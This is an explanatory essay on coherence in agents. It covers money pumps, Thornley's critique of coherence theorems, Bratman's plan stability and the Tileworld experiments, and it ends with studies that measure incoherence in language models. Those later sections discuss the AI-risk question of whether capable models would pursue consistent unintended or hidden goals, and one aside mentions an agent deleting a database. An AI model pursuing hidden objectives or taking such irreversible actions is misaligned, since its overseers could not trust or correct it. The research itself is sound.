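In decision theory, an agent is coherent when its preferences over outcomes, and over lotteries on those outcomes, are consistent with one another. The standard statement of what this requires is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out before criticising what AI researchers have made of it. An observer can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

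- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, it still does when a third lottery replaces the same share of each.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

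The usual argument for obeying such conditions is the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards even though it knew from the start which trades were coming. Suppose an agent prefers a cached site to one with tuned queries, tuned queries to small images, and small images to a cached site. A contractor who can install one improvement at a time charges 10 euros per swap. The agent starts with small images and pays for tuned queries, then for a cache, then for small images again. It now has its original site and 30 euros less, and its preferences still favour making the same trades again.

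Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates the same fault with someone who wastes a lot of time on taxi rides because their preferences among cities are circular. The argument does not establish which city anyone should prefer. The essay notes that there are at least six consistent ways to rank pizza toppings, and any of them would keep a person from paying to end up where they started.

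An agent can lose by reversing its own choices even if nobody profits from it. Agent B spent five days undoing its own work, and those days count as a loss unless the observer invents a goal to fit the behavior and assumes that B values the swapping itself.

#### Why news makes a difference

Agent A also changed its plan more than once, and a contractor might hope to profit from that. Suppose that on Monday A holds a work order for caching and pays 1 euro to exchange it for one for images. When the measurement comes in, A pays another euro to change back. It now holds the order it started with and is 2 euros poorer, which looks much like one cycle of a money pump.

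But nobody who knew only what A knew on Monday could have counted on the second payment. The measurement was more likely than not to favour images, in which case A would have kept its new order. More generally, the average of the estimates A might hold after the measurement equals the estimate it held before, so A had no reason to expect its opinion of images to fall. A contractor who already knew the result could have planned both sales, but would be profiting from A's ignorance. Thornley likewise holds that if an agent does not know what trades are coming, its losses need not indicate any defect in its preferences. If A had known on Monday that a free measurement was due on Tuesday, it would have waited, because the expected fees are 0.625 euros for waiting and 1.375 euros for exchanging the order at once.

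The cycle also doesn't repeat. After the measurement, A is satisfied with caching, so the contractor can't sell it anything more until A learns something else it didn't expect.

A's immunity depends on how it learns. Conditionalization requires an agent that observes some evidence to adopt the probabilities it previously assigned on the supposition of that evidence. Thornley reports that an agent that updates in any other way can be led into a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Such an agent might expect on Monday to think less of images on Tuesday, whatever the measurement showed. Because its change of mind wouldn't depend on what the measurement found, a contractor could plan for it in advance.

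#### When a reversal without news costs something

Time alone can reverse a preference. Kanwal and Tran describe research on present bias, in which people plan to wait for the better of two rewards while both are distant, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach, even though they have learned nothing in between.

A shop agent with the same bias might halve the value of anything it can't have today. It must choose between a quick repair worth 60 on Thursday and a thorough one worth 100 on Friday. On Monday these count as 30 and 50, so the agent prefers the thorough repair. On Thursday the quick repair counts as 60 and the thorough one still as 50, so the agent prefers the quick one. A contractor who understands this can sell it the thorough repair on Monday in exchange for the quick one plus 1 euro, then reverse the trade on Thursday for another euro. The contractor can predict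 both trades from the date alone and repeat them every week.

This exploitation works only if the agent values the difference enough to pay for each swap and fails to plan around its own reversal. An agent that drifts between two options it considers equally good will not pay for either swap, though it may still waste effort by drifting. An agent that can foresee Thursday's preference can decline Monday's offer, or arrange on Monday to make the later swap impossible. A single lasting change of taste gives a contractor at most one pair of sales, because repeated exploitation requires the agent to return predictably to an option it has rejected.

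### Does avoiding loss require a utility function?

Many writers on AI risk have drawn a stronger conclusion from money pumps. They argue that there are *coherence theorems*, according to which any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers conclude that a very capable AI system would maximise expected utility, because it would not choose dominated strategies.

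Thornley objects that none of the theorems usually cited establishes this claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies. The results about bets that guarantee a loss do, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem also concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. That leaves the money-pump arguments, which are not theorems because they rely on possibly false assumptions about how an agent will act.

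His main target is Completeness. An agent can prefer one option, be indifferent, or have what he calls a *preferential gap*. Slightly improving one option distinguishes a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. An indifferent person would then prefer the egg, so this person has a gap and their preferences are incomplete.

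An agent with two terminal goals could easily be in this position. Suppose it wants both speed and sharp pictures but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. It can take a fast site now, or it can decline and then choose between a site with sharp pictures and a slightly slower version of the fast one. It has no preference between the sharp site and either fast one. Its preferences therefore allow it to decline the fast site and then take the slower version, which is plainly a loss. Thornley takes a money pump with this structure from the philosophers Ruth Chang and Johan Gustafsson.

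He replies that the agent can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After declining the fast site, the agent may not take the slower version, so it takes the sharp pictures. This violates none of its preferences, because it never preferred the slower version to the sharp pictures. He shows that the policy defeats every money pump for Completeness, and that it never forces the agent to act against a preference so long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume Completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

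In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader said that the post seemed wrong and that Thornley would need a stronger case against Completeness and against other possible ways to establish coherence arguments. The reader also objected to the title, since the theorems Thornley cites are real and concern agents that act with a certain kind of coherence. The objection to the title depends largely on how "coherence theorem" is defined. If the term covers any proof that avoiding some kind of self-defeat brings some kind of consistency, then several exist. Thornley's narrower point still holds, because none of them proves that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must have a utility function.

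A weaker version of the original argument does not need such a theorem. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats coherence arguments as describing a pressure on agents to revise their preferences. The pressure is easy to see for an agent with circular preferences, because it loses something each time it trades around the circle. Thornley's policy does not protect such an agent, since his proof assumes that preferences are not circular. The pressure looks much weaker for an agent with gaps in its preferences, which can avoid the loss by remembering what it has turned down and need not set an exchange rate between the options it cannot compare.

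That memory may be hard to maintain. Suppose one part of the agent handles the images and another handles the server, and neither has a record of what the other has refused. The first makes the pictures two points worse to save 0.1 seconds. The second restores the two points but makes the pages 0.3 seconds slower. The pictures are now as sharp as before, and the pages are 0.2 seconds slower than at the start. If the agent as a whole had followed Thornley's policy, it would have refused the second trade because the result is worse than the site it had given up, but neither part had the information to recognize this.

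An agent can be terminally coherent without a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome. For example, it might want both speed and sharp pictures and never accept less of both, but have no fixed rate for trading one for the other. Suppose this agent is twice offered a choice between the sharp site and the slower one. It might take the slower one the first time and refuse it the second time, only because it had turned down the fast site before the second choice. An observer who saw only the final choices might wrongly judge the agent inconsistent.

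### Steady subgoals that defeat one another

An agent can also keep every subgoal all week and still serve its aim badly. Suppose an agent in the shop has two subgoals. It keeps a cache of finished pages, which alone would cut the load time from 3.4 seconds to 1.9. It also reorganises the database every few minutes, which alone would cut it to 2.7. But each reorganisation empties the cache, so with both, the pages take 2.7 seconds to load. The aim and both subgoals stay fixed, and each subgoal would serve the aim without the other. This is a failure of fit between levels, and the agent would do better if it stopped reorganising the database.

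Efforts can cancel out over time too. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other. They cover less ground in either direction than one driver would alone. A company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities wastes effort in the same way, even if none of them tries to thwart the others. In these examples the terminal goals themselves conflict, whereas in the shop both subgoals serve the same terminal goal.

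An observer can sometimes find such faults without knowing the agent's terminal goal. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a program that stores Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If the fourth, fifth and sixth entries are 3, 5 and 11, an observer can tell that at least one is wrong without checking the rest of the list. Similarly, if an agent wants more storage only for its cache, and would pay 80 euros for the storage but only 50 for a working cache, the two figures conflict whatever the cache is for.

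In February 2026, a participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* proposed two terms that help describe these cases. *Relative coherence* is how well an agent's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts would achieve. *Absolute coherence* is the ability to put many things together at all. To judge relative coherence, the participant asks how poorly the parts are coordinated, how much value the agent is forgoing, and whether there are opportunities for arbitrage between its activities. The image and server parts offered an opportunity for arbitrage because they traded at different rates.

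The participant gives no formula, but a rough one can be worked out from the shop example. If the agent reorganised the database once a night, the cache would survive the day and the pages might load in 1.8 seconds. That small change would save 1.6 seconds, and the agent has so far saved 0.7, or about 44 per cent of that. An agent that can only compress images, and does so as well as possible, saves all of the 0.2 seconds it could save. It scores 100 per cent for relative coherence but very little for absolute coherence, and its owner would still prefer the first agent.

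*Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* draws a similar distinction. One measure starts from an ideal mind and subtracts for faults such as thrashing, which means wasting resources by switching back and forth between tasks. A rock scores fairly well on this measure because it has no such faults. The other measure starts from a rock and adds whatever the mind's actions, taken together, can accomplish in the world.

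Relative coherence can fall while absolute coherence rises. The LessWrong participant suggests that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more, and that an infant with about five possible actions coordinates them well to get food and sleep. Someone who learns a textbook's theorems superficially can solve more problems than before, but understands those theorems less thoroughly than the rest of their mathematics. Another participant replies that this last case is milder than real self-defeat, because the new theorems help the old understanding less than they could but don't damage it.

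In the shop example, the agent that kept emptying its own cache had parts that undid each other's work. The agent that could only compress images would present a different case if it learned to run a cache but at first stored only half the pages it should. Its relative coherence would drop below 100 per cent, even though the shop's pages would load faster than ever.

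## Plans: when frequent revision is a fault

An agent may get little done because it keeps stopping to choose between plans, even if all its plans serve its terminal goal and none undoes another. Suppose an agent looking after the web shop asks every half hour whether caching or faster queries is the better plan, and takes ten minutes to decide. Both plans are sensible and it keeps all its finished work, but it spends a third of the week deciding. If coherence required only that plans serve the goal, this agent would be slow but fully coherent. Bratman's work on planning gives a reason to require more of a coherent agent.

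### Why an agent with limited time needs stable plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) sets out a theory of planning that gives two reasons to form intentions about the future instead of waiting to decide when the time comes. Deliberation takes time and effort, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. For example, Bratman's spouse can plan to meet him at the airport only if he has settled when he is flying.

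Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent. One part of the program looks for means to the ends the agent has already adopted, and another looks for new opportunities when its surroundings change. Both send their options to a filter, which removes any that conflict with the agent's existing plans, and the agent weighs only the rest. Unfinished plans are useful because they rule out less. An agent that plans to spend all its cash at lunch can't also plan to pay cash for a book, but it can plan to buy the book and decide later how to pay.

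The filter saves time only if the agent's plans remain stable. But the agent makes them with incomplete knowledge, so it must also be able to reconsider them. The design includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option even though it conflicts with a plan. Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when a conflicting option makes it reconsider its plan, and *bold* when it keeps to the plan.

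The hard cases lie between news that makes a plan impossible and news that adds another reason for it. For example, someone on the way to the theatre might learn that a string quartet is playing the same evening. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgment of what is desirable given what the agent now knows. On his view, there is no general reason to act on the intention if that judgment turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison can lead us to overlook the effort of reconsidering. The theatre-goer has probably arranged other things around the play, and would have to check whether they all fit with the concert. If switching would bring too little benefit to justify that effort, it is reasonable to go on to the theatre, even for someone who would have chosen the concert after thinking it over.

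Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a faulty display and takes along a new picture tube, expecting the old one to be burnt out.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast right down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Caution pays, because this is far cheaper |
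| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, because the small gain is less than the cost of deciding |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | Caution doesn't pay |
| A spare tube of another kind, worse than Rosie's | Carries on | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Carries on | Boldness doesn't pay |
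| A slightly better spare, but comparing would hold up important work | Carries on | Boldness pays |

Rosie changes plan only in the first two cases, and only one of those changes is worth the thought it takes. In the fifth case, Rosie should change plan but doesn't. Counting plan changes would group the best decision in the table with a poor one.

Bratman and colleagues argue that no design could always avoid such mistakes. An override that reopened a plan only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change would need the result of that deliberation in advance, so the agent could skip deliberating and take the new option. A real override has to rely on an estimate of whether deliberation is worthwhile. Making it less sensitive reduces wasted deliberation but causes the agent to miss more good opportunities, and making it more sensitive does the opposite. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration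 in Artificial Agents*, stresses that the check must also take much less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. He proposes that an agent reopen a plan when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. For Rosie, that might be price, since turning up the contrast costs nothing.

### Whether a past plan binds a present agent

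The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) that what is rational for an agent now depends only on its attitudes now, so no rational requirements apply across time. The agent's earlier attitudes matter as evidence about the world, much as another person's would. Part of his case comes from puzzles about personal identity. If a person could split in two, we would have to know which of the two, if either, was the original before we could say who was bound by the original's intentions. Yet the answer seems irrelevant to how well either is thinking. The puzzle is practical for software agents, because an engineer can copy one halfway through a plan.

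Hedden holds that changing a plan is not in itself irrational. He can still criticise an agent that reopens its decision every half hour, because each time it may know that reconsidering will take ten minutes and probably change nothing. This criticism rests on what the agent believes at the time, so Hedden can accept much of what Bratman says about the time and effort that deliberation takes.

Bratman points out that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan, and that anyone who regularly did would get stuck deliberating. People usually keep or reconsider plans out of habit. Bratman judges the habit by its long-run effects, and each decision by whether it came from a good habit. So it can be reasonable to have kept a plan even when reconsidering would have led to a better result. By contrast, someone who considers only present attitudes has no obvious reason to excuse a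 bad result because a good habit produced it.

J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule-based versions of utilitarianism, that following a useful rule when breaking it would do more good is mere "rule-worship", can also be raised against Bratman's position. Bratman tries to avoid this by limiting his argument to cases in which the agent doesn't deliberate about whether to reconsider its plan, and so doesn't knowingly refuse a better option. He conjectures that the designers of artificial planners may not need this limit. That seems plausible, since a designer chooses a policy once, for every situation the agent will meet, and can accept some bad results in exchange for a good average.

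Bratman has other replies that don't rest on the time and effort deliberation takes. On his view, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* explains it, having a plan includes needing a special reason to give it up. An agent that dropped its plans whenever its estimates shifted would have only forecasts of its own behaviour. Bratman also holds that planning supports self-governance, and *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) asks whether a planning agent would still accept the norms of planning after reflecting on them. These replies suit people better than software, because an AI agent need not care about governing its own life. The time and effort of deliberation, by contrast, affect any agent with limited time to act.

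The dispute also matters less for judging coherence than for judging rationality. Plan stability is a property of behaviour over a period, and an observer can measure how much an agent loses by lacking it without deciding whether the agent was irrational at any single moment.

### The Tileworld experiments

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world to test such costs. A robot moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes for points. Objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets, even while the robot is thinking, so a hole may vanish while the robot is on its way there, or a better one may open nearby. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the right strategy for controlling thought would depend largely on the kind of world the agent was in.

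*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsidered far more often. According to Michael Wooldridge's textbook on multi-agent systems, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents when it changed quickly.

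Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the work with a more complex task. The original robot had only one kind of goal and got the same score however it filled a hole, so it had little to deliberate about. The new one also had to keep itself fueled and build stockpiles of tiles, and it earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to the hole's. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted long enough for the robot to move 80,000 units of distance. The most committed robot seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed always stopped to weigh any change it noticed. Pollack measured success by the robot's score, adjusted to a common scale.

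More committed robots tended to score higher, but beyond a certain point extra commitment brought no further improvement. The gap between the most and least committed robots was modest but statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. The gap grew and then shrank as the rate increased, and the least committed robots never outscored the most committed. Its *t* statistic, which compares the gap with the random variation in the scores, rose from 1.1 at a rate of 1 to 7.0 at a rate of 20, then fell to 0.7 at a rate of 60.

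Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects of faster change. In a slow world, few new options turn up, and the robot has time to consider them. As change speeds up, each pause for thought does more harm, so commitment becomes more valuable. But a robot in a fast world completes fewer of its possible tasks, so it also loses more by ignoring a good one. At the fastest setting, both robots failed at nearly everything, so the lack of a gap between them is poor evidence that commitment had stopped mattering.

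The two sets of experiments disagree about worlds that change quickly, since Pollack found no rate of change at which cautious agents did better. The robots had different tasks and used different versions of filtering, so neither result gives a general rule for how often agents should replan. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge responded to this uncertainty by letting the agent decide during the run whether to reconsider, using its knowledge of how the world tends to change. They report that this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies in the Tileworld.

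### When replanning pays for itself

Schut and Wooldridge's agent treats deliberation as one more action, whose value is the improvement it should bring minus the loss from the time it takes. The statistician I. J. Good had made the same allowance in what he called type II rationality, which Schut and Wooldridge describe in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* as maximising expected utility after taking the losses from deliberation into account.

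A small example gives the break-even point. An agent has one hour of work left and can spend 5 minutes replanning first. If something has changed since it last planned, the old plan will waste 20 minutes and a new one will avoid the waste. If nothing has changed, replanning produces the same plan again. Where p is the probability of a change, the expected gain in minutes is

20p − 5,

which is zero when p = 0.25. At p = 0.1 the agent loses 3 minutes on average by replanning, and at p = 0.5 it gains 5. In general, the break-even probability is the cost of replanning divided by what a new plan saves when the world has changed.

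On a longer job, an outdated plan goes on wasting 20 minutes of every hour until the agent replans. Suppose that a change occurs between one hour and the next with probability q, and that the agent replans every n hours at a cost of c minutes. Its average loss per hour is then

[c + 20 · (n − (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / q)] / n.

The expression multiplied by 20 is the expected number of hours, out of n, that the agent spends on an outdated plan. The interval with the smallest loss depends on both the rate of change and the cost of planning:

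| Chance of a change each hour | Best interval if replanning costs 5 minutes | Best interval if it costs 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 hours | 15 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 in 2 | 1 hour | 2 or 3 hours |

Replanning every hour is therefore the best choice in one of these six situations and wastes time in the other five. Faster change always favours more frequent replanning here, because each replanning takes the same time however much has changed. Pollack's least committed robot stopped for every change it noticed, so it also lost more time to reconsidering when the world changed faster.

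An agent that can quickly check for signs of change can do better than one that replans every time. In the one-hour job with p = 0.1, suppose that an alarm that takes no time to check goes off in 80 per cent of the cases where something has changed and 10 per cent of those where nothing has. It then goes off 17 per cent of the time, and the probability of a change when it does is 0.08 / 0.17, or about 0.47, well above break-even. Replanning only when the alarm sounds gains 0.75 minutes on average, whereas replanning every time loses 3. Even so, more than half of the replannings prompted by the alarm achieve nothing. An observer therefore can't conclude that an agent plans poorly from one occasion on which it stopped to think and learned nothing.

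### Commitments that an agent keeps breaking

An agent's plans are most clearly incoherent when it keeps making and abandoning the same commitment, even though its past failures should have led it to change its approach.

Suppose an agent decides on Monday to move the shop's records to a better database and spends 8 hours copying them. Only a short check and the switch remain for Tuesday, and switching would save 40 hours of later work. On Tuesday the agent drops the project, though it has learned nothing new about either database. By the following Monday the copy is out of date, and the agent commits to the same move and starts copying again.

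The first attempt was reasonable. An attempt takes 8 hours and success saves 40, so trying is worthwhile if the agent has more than a 0.2 chance of finishing. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating a probability from a record, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. That is 0.5 before the first attempt and exactly 0.2 after three failures. After four it is about 0.17, and a fifth attempt would lose an average of 1.3 hours. From then on, the agent's record is a reason not to try again, unless something has changed that makes it more likely to finish.

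A fixed terminal goal doesn't excuse this. The agent may want an efficient shop throughout, and finishing the move would serve that goal every time. But the goal justifies the eight hours of copying only if the agent is likely to finish, and by the fifth Monday it isn't. If the agent expects to finish, its belief conflicts with its record. If it expects to give up, its plan conflicts with its belief, which Bratman's consistency requirement rules out. The constant goal even makes the fault easier to establish, because all those Mondays were wasted by the same standard.

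An agent can reasonably try again after repeated failures. If finishing would save 400 hours, the same rule would support further attempts until the agent had abandoned 49 of them. If a power cut had ended every attempt so far and the owner had since installed a generator, the old failures would be weak evidence about the next attempt. The agent could also respond to its record by copying the database in parts that stay useful if it stops, or by arranging for another program to make the switch on Tuesday. Either way, it would end the cycle by revising its plan again.

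Hedden could also fault the decision on the fifth Monday, since the present beliefs of an agent that remembers its failures include evidence against the plan. If the agent keeps no memory from week to week, each Monday's decision may be reasonable given what it knows, and only the sequence is defective. The remedy also depends on why the agent stopped on Tuesday. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, observes that agents sometimes abandon plans without reconsidering them, and proposes a further norm for such cases. An agent that lost track of the database project would need a better memory of its plans, while one that reconsidered the project every Tuesday would need a higher threshold for reconsidering.

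### What a count of plan changes can show

A count of plan changes leaves out the times an agent reconsiders its plan and keeps it. Cariani separates the question of when to reopen a plan from the question of how to revise it, and an agent can reopen a plan when it shouldn't without ever revising it. The agent that spends a third of its week choosing between caching and queries might choose caching every time, and its count of plan changes would then be zero.

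A count of plan changes is more useful when the observer also knows how often the agent's situation changed. If an agent changed plan forty times in a week but received only three pieces of relevant news, most of the changes had some other source. They might still have been sensible, because an agent can find a flaw in its plan just by thinking about it, but the observer would have good reason to read the log. An agent that never changed plan while thirty relevant things happened was either lucky in its first plan or too bold.

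Comparing how often two agents revise their plans is fair only if they face the same changes and planning takes them the same effort. Even then, the agent that revises more often may be the one that notices more.

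## What measurements of language models observe

Researchers who measure the coherence of language models seldom follow one agent through its changes of plan. They have mostly asked people how coherent various systems seem, or given a model the same task many times and compared the results. These comparisons depend on what the researchers count as the same behaviour, which might be picking the same letter on a multiple-choice test, passing the same software tests, writing similar text or taking the same position on a question.

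### A survey of opinions about coherence

Sohl-Dickstein tested the hot mess hypothesis in 2023 by asking for help from scientists he knew, who had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five raters then sorted the entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each rater. When he averaged the ranks, the more intelligent living creatures, organisations and machine learning models tended to rank as less coherent than others of their kind.

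The coherence raters received one question in three wordings, intended to make it less ambiguous. But the wordings concern different levels, and agents in the web shop can do well on one and badly on another.

| Wording, in brief | What it asks about | How two shop agents would do |
|---|---|---|
| Does optimising one fixed utility function explain the behaviour? | One terminal goal, or several with fixed rates of exchange | An agent that wants speed and sharp pictures, with no fixed rate between them, does badly |
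| Does the behaviour match a self-consistent set of goals? | Terminal coherence, however large the set | The same agent does well |
| Is the entity free of self-undermining behaviour? | Fit between levels | An agent that keeps emptying its own cache does badly, although its aim never changes |

Each rater had to combine these into a single ranking. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* expects that the wordings about goals made most raters think of something with one specific goal. Those raters would rank a thermostat as more coherent than Google. If so, the survey may show only that more intelligent entities pursue more complicated goals, which would be unsurprising.

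The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed widely, which suggests that they interpreted the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein says this should make us suspicious of what the question measures, and proposes that a later survey deliberately vary the wording. He also notes that the trend in the averages is larger than their error bars, so chance is a less likely explanation. But an average of six rankings is hard to interpret if the raters were ranking different properties.

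Sohl-Dickstein adds that people may rate intelligent entities as less coherent because they understand fewer of those entities' actions. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because more of its behaviour puzzles us. Someone who didn't know about the supplier's storage limit could make the same mistake after seeing Agent A abandon caching and return to it two days later. The survey therefore records opinions about behaviour, at whichever level, terminal or instrumental, each rater had in mind. Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot experiment with suggestive results.

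### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with repeated runs. They usually gave a model each task 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how far its separate answers scatter around that average. For a set of questions,

error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

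The result ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, where its average is correct and all its errors are variation around that average.

Suppose two models each make two estimates of a page's load time, which is actually 2.0 seconds. The first model answers 2.4 and 2.6. Its average is 2.5, so its squared bias is 0.25, its variance is 0.01 and its error-incoherence is 0.01 / 0.26, or about 0.04. The second model answers 1.9 and 2.1. Its variance is also 0.01, but it has no bias, so its error-incoherence is 1, the highest possible score. The second model is therefore rated more incoherent, even though it is more accurate and its answers vary by the same amount.

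Hägele and colleagues ran the experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes and so let them compare small and large models. They also trained small networks. They compared different things across runs depending on the task.

| Task | What they compared | Level |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU, multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge | The letter chosen, or the probability given to each letter | Single outputs |
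| SWE-bench Verified, 500 repairs to real software | Which unit tests (small automatic checks) the repaired program passed | The result of a plan |
| Questions about AI safety, with set answers | The answer chosen | Single outputs |
| The same questions without set answers | An embedding of the final answer, which is a list of numbers that represents a text | Single outputs |
| Imitating an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | How far from that point the network was after a given number of steps | The result of a series of steps |

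The measure reflects an agent's plans only through their results. Two software repairs count as identical if they pass the same tests, even if the agent followed unrelated plans to make them, or changed plan five times during one and never during the other.

The imitation task comes closest to involving a terminal goal, because the researchers chose the function that the network was supposed to minimise. But they supplied that goal rather than inferring it from behaviour. The variation in this task also has a different source, the starting point. The network always produced its most probable next digit, so it would take the same path from the same starting point. The researchers measured how its results varied across 4,096 starting points.

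None of these measures identifies a terminal goal. A model may give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question in every run because it has a false belief about chemistry, and its error would then be pure bias without a wrong aim. Scattered answers don't show that an aim is missing either, since a model may try to answer correctly every time and make different mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues need an average answer and a correct one to calculate bias, so they chose tasks that have both. For free-text answers about safety, they report only variance, because bias has no clear definition there. In their blog post about the work, they write that the need for well-defined targets limits what they can confidently measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

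### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how much reasoning a model wrote before answering, and software repairs by how many actions it took. The most consistent finding was that groups with longer reasoning or more actions had higher error-incoherence, in every model family and on every kind of task. In the Qwen3 family, the relationship was nearly the same at every model size, although the larger models answered more questions correctly.

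Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the runs on each question at that question's median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had substantially higher error-incoherence. Software repairs showed the same pattern when split by number of actions.

This comparison controls for differences in question difficulty, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistent answers. A model that is unsure on a particular run may both think longer and choose less predictably. A long argument may also be able to end plausibly at more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model writes it.

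Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how long a model may think, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning alone caused error-incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it. The researchers suggest that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes, which could hide a harmful effect of length.

They also averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. A system that averages answers this way can therefore have much lower error-incoherence than the model inside it. This method suits tests better than agents, because an agent that has deleted a database usually can't undo the deletion and try again.

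### Larger models

The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though they describe this trend as noisy. Results were similar for Gemma 3, while Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions. Accuracy improved with size in all three families.

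Size had a clearer effect on the networks that imitated an optimiser, which ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a growing share of the error. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not a wrong aim. Sohl-Dickstein replies that he is confused by the distinction between ability and propensity, since a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way. But the distinction matters for inferring goals. Some of the small networks lost the correct path and then stagnated, which gives them a large bias, but it would be odd to conclude that they were aiming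 for the places where they got stuck.

They also disagree about how to summarise the results. RobertM says that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments, and that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the summary depends on how one weighs the experiments. He says there is a robust link between intelligence and incoherence in two of the three settings, the optimiser networks and the 2023 survey, and that results are mixed in the third, the Qwen3 models.

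That count is hard to accept, because the survey recorded opinions about several levels at once, while the other two settings measured shares of error. The two sides disagree less about the data than the dispute suggests. Sohl-Dickstein calls the relationship with size complex, and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls it inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein maintains that the relationship with length is extremely robust, and RobertM accepts that the researchers could have honestly reported a result about length.

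### What the share of error leaves out

RobertM mainly objects that people don't ordinarily use "incoherence" to mean the share of error that comes from variance. A model with a bias of a millionth and a variance of a thousandth would be almost perfectly "incoherent" while making hardly any errors. Sohl-Dickstein answers that this would still be reassuring, because any unintended goal the model pursued would not be consistent between copies or over time. His inference requires the variation in results to come from variation in goals, but an agent with one steady goal and slightly unreliable methods could produce the same figures.

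Another of the study's authors, who had conceded that the name caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term in the discussion under *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*. The author also named two properties the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single run resemble one another.

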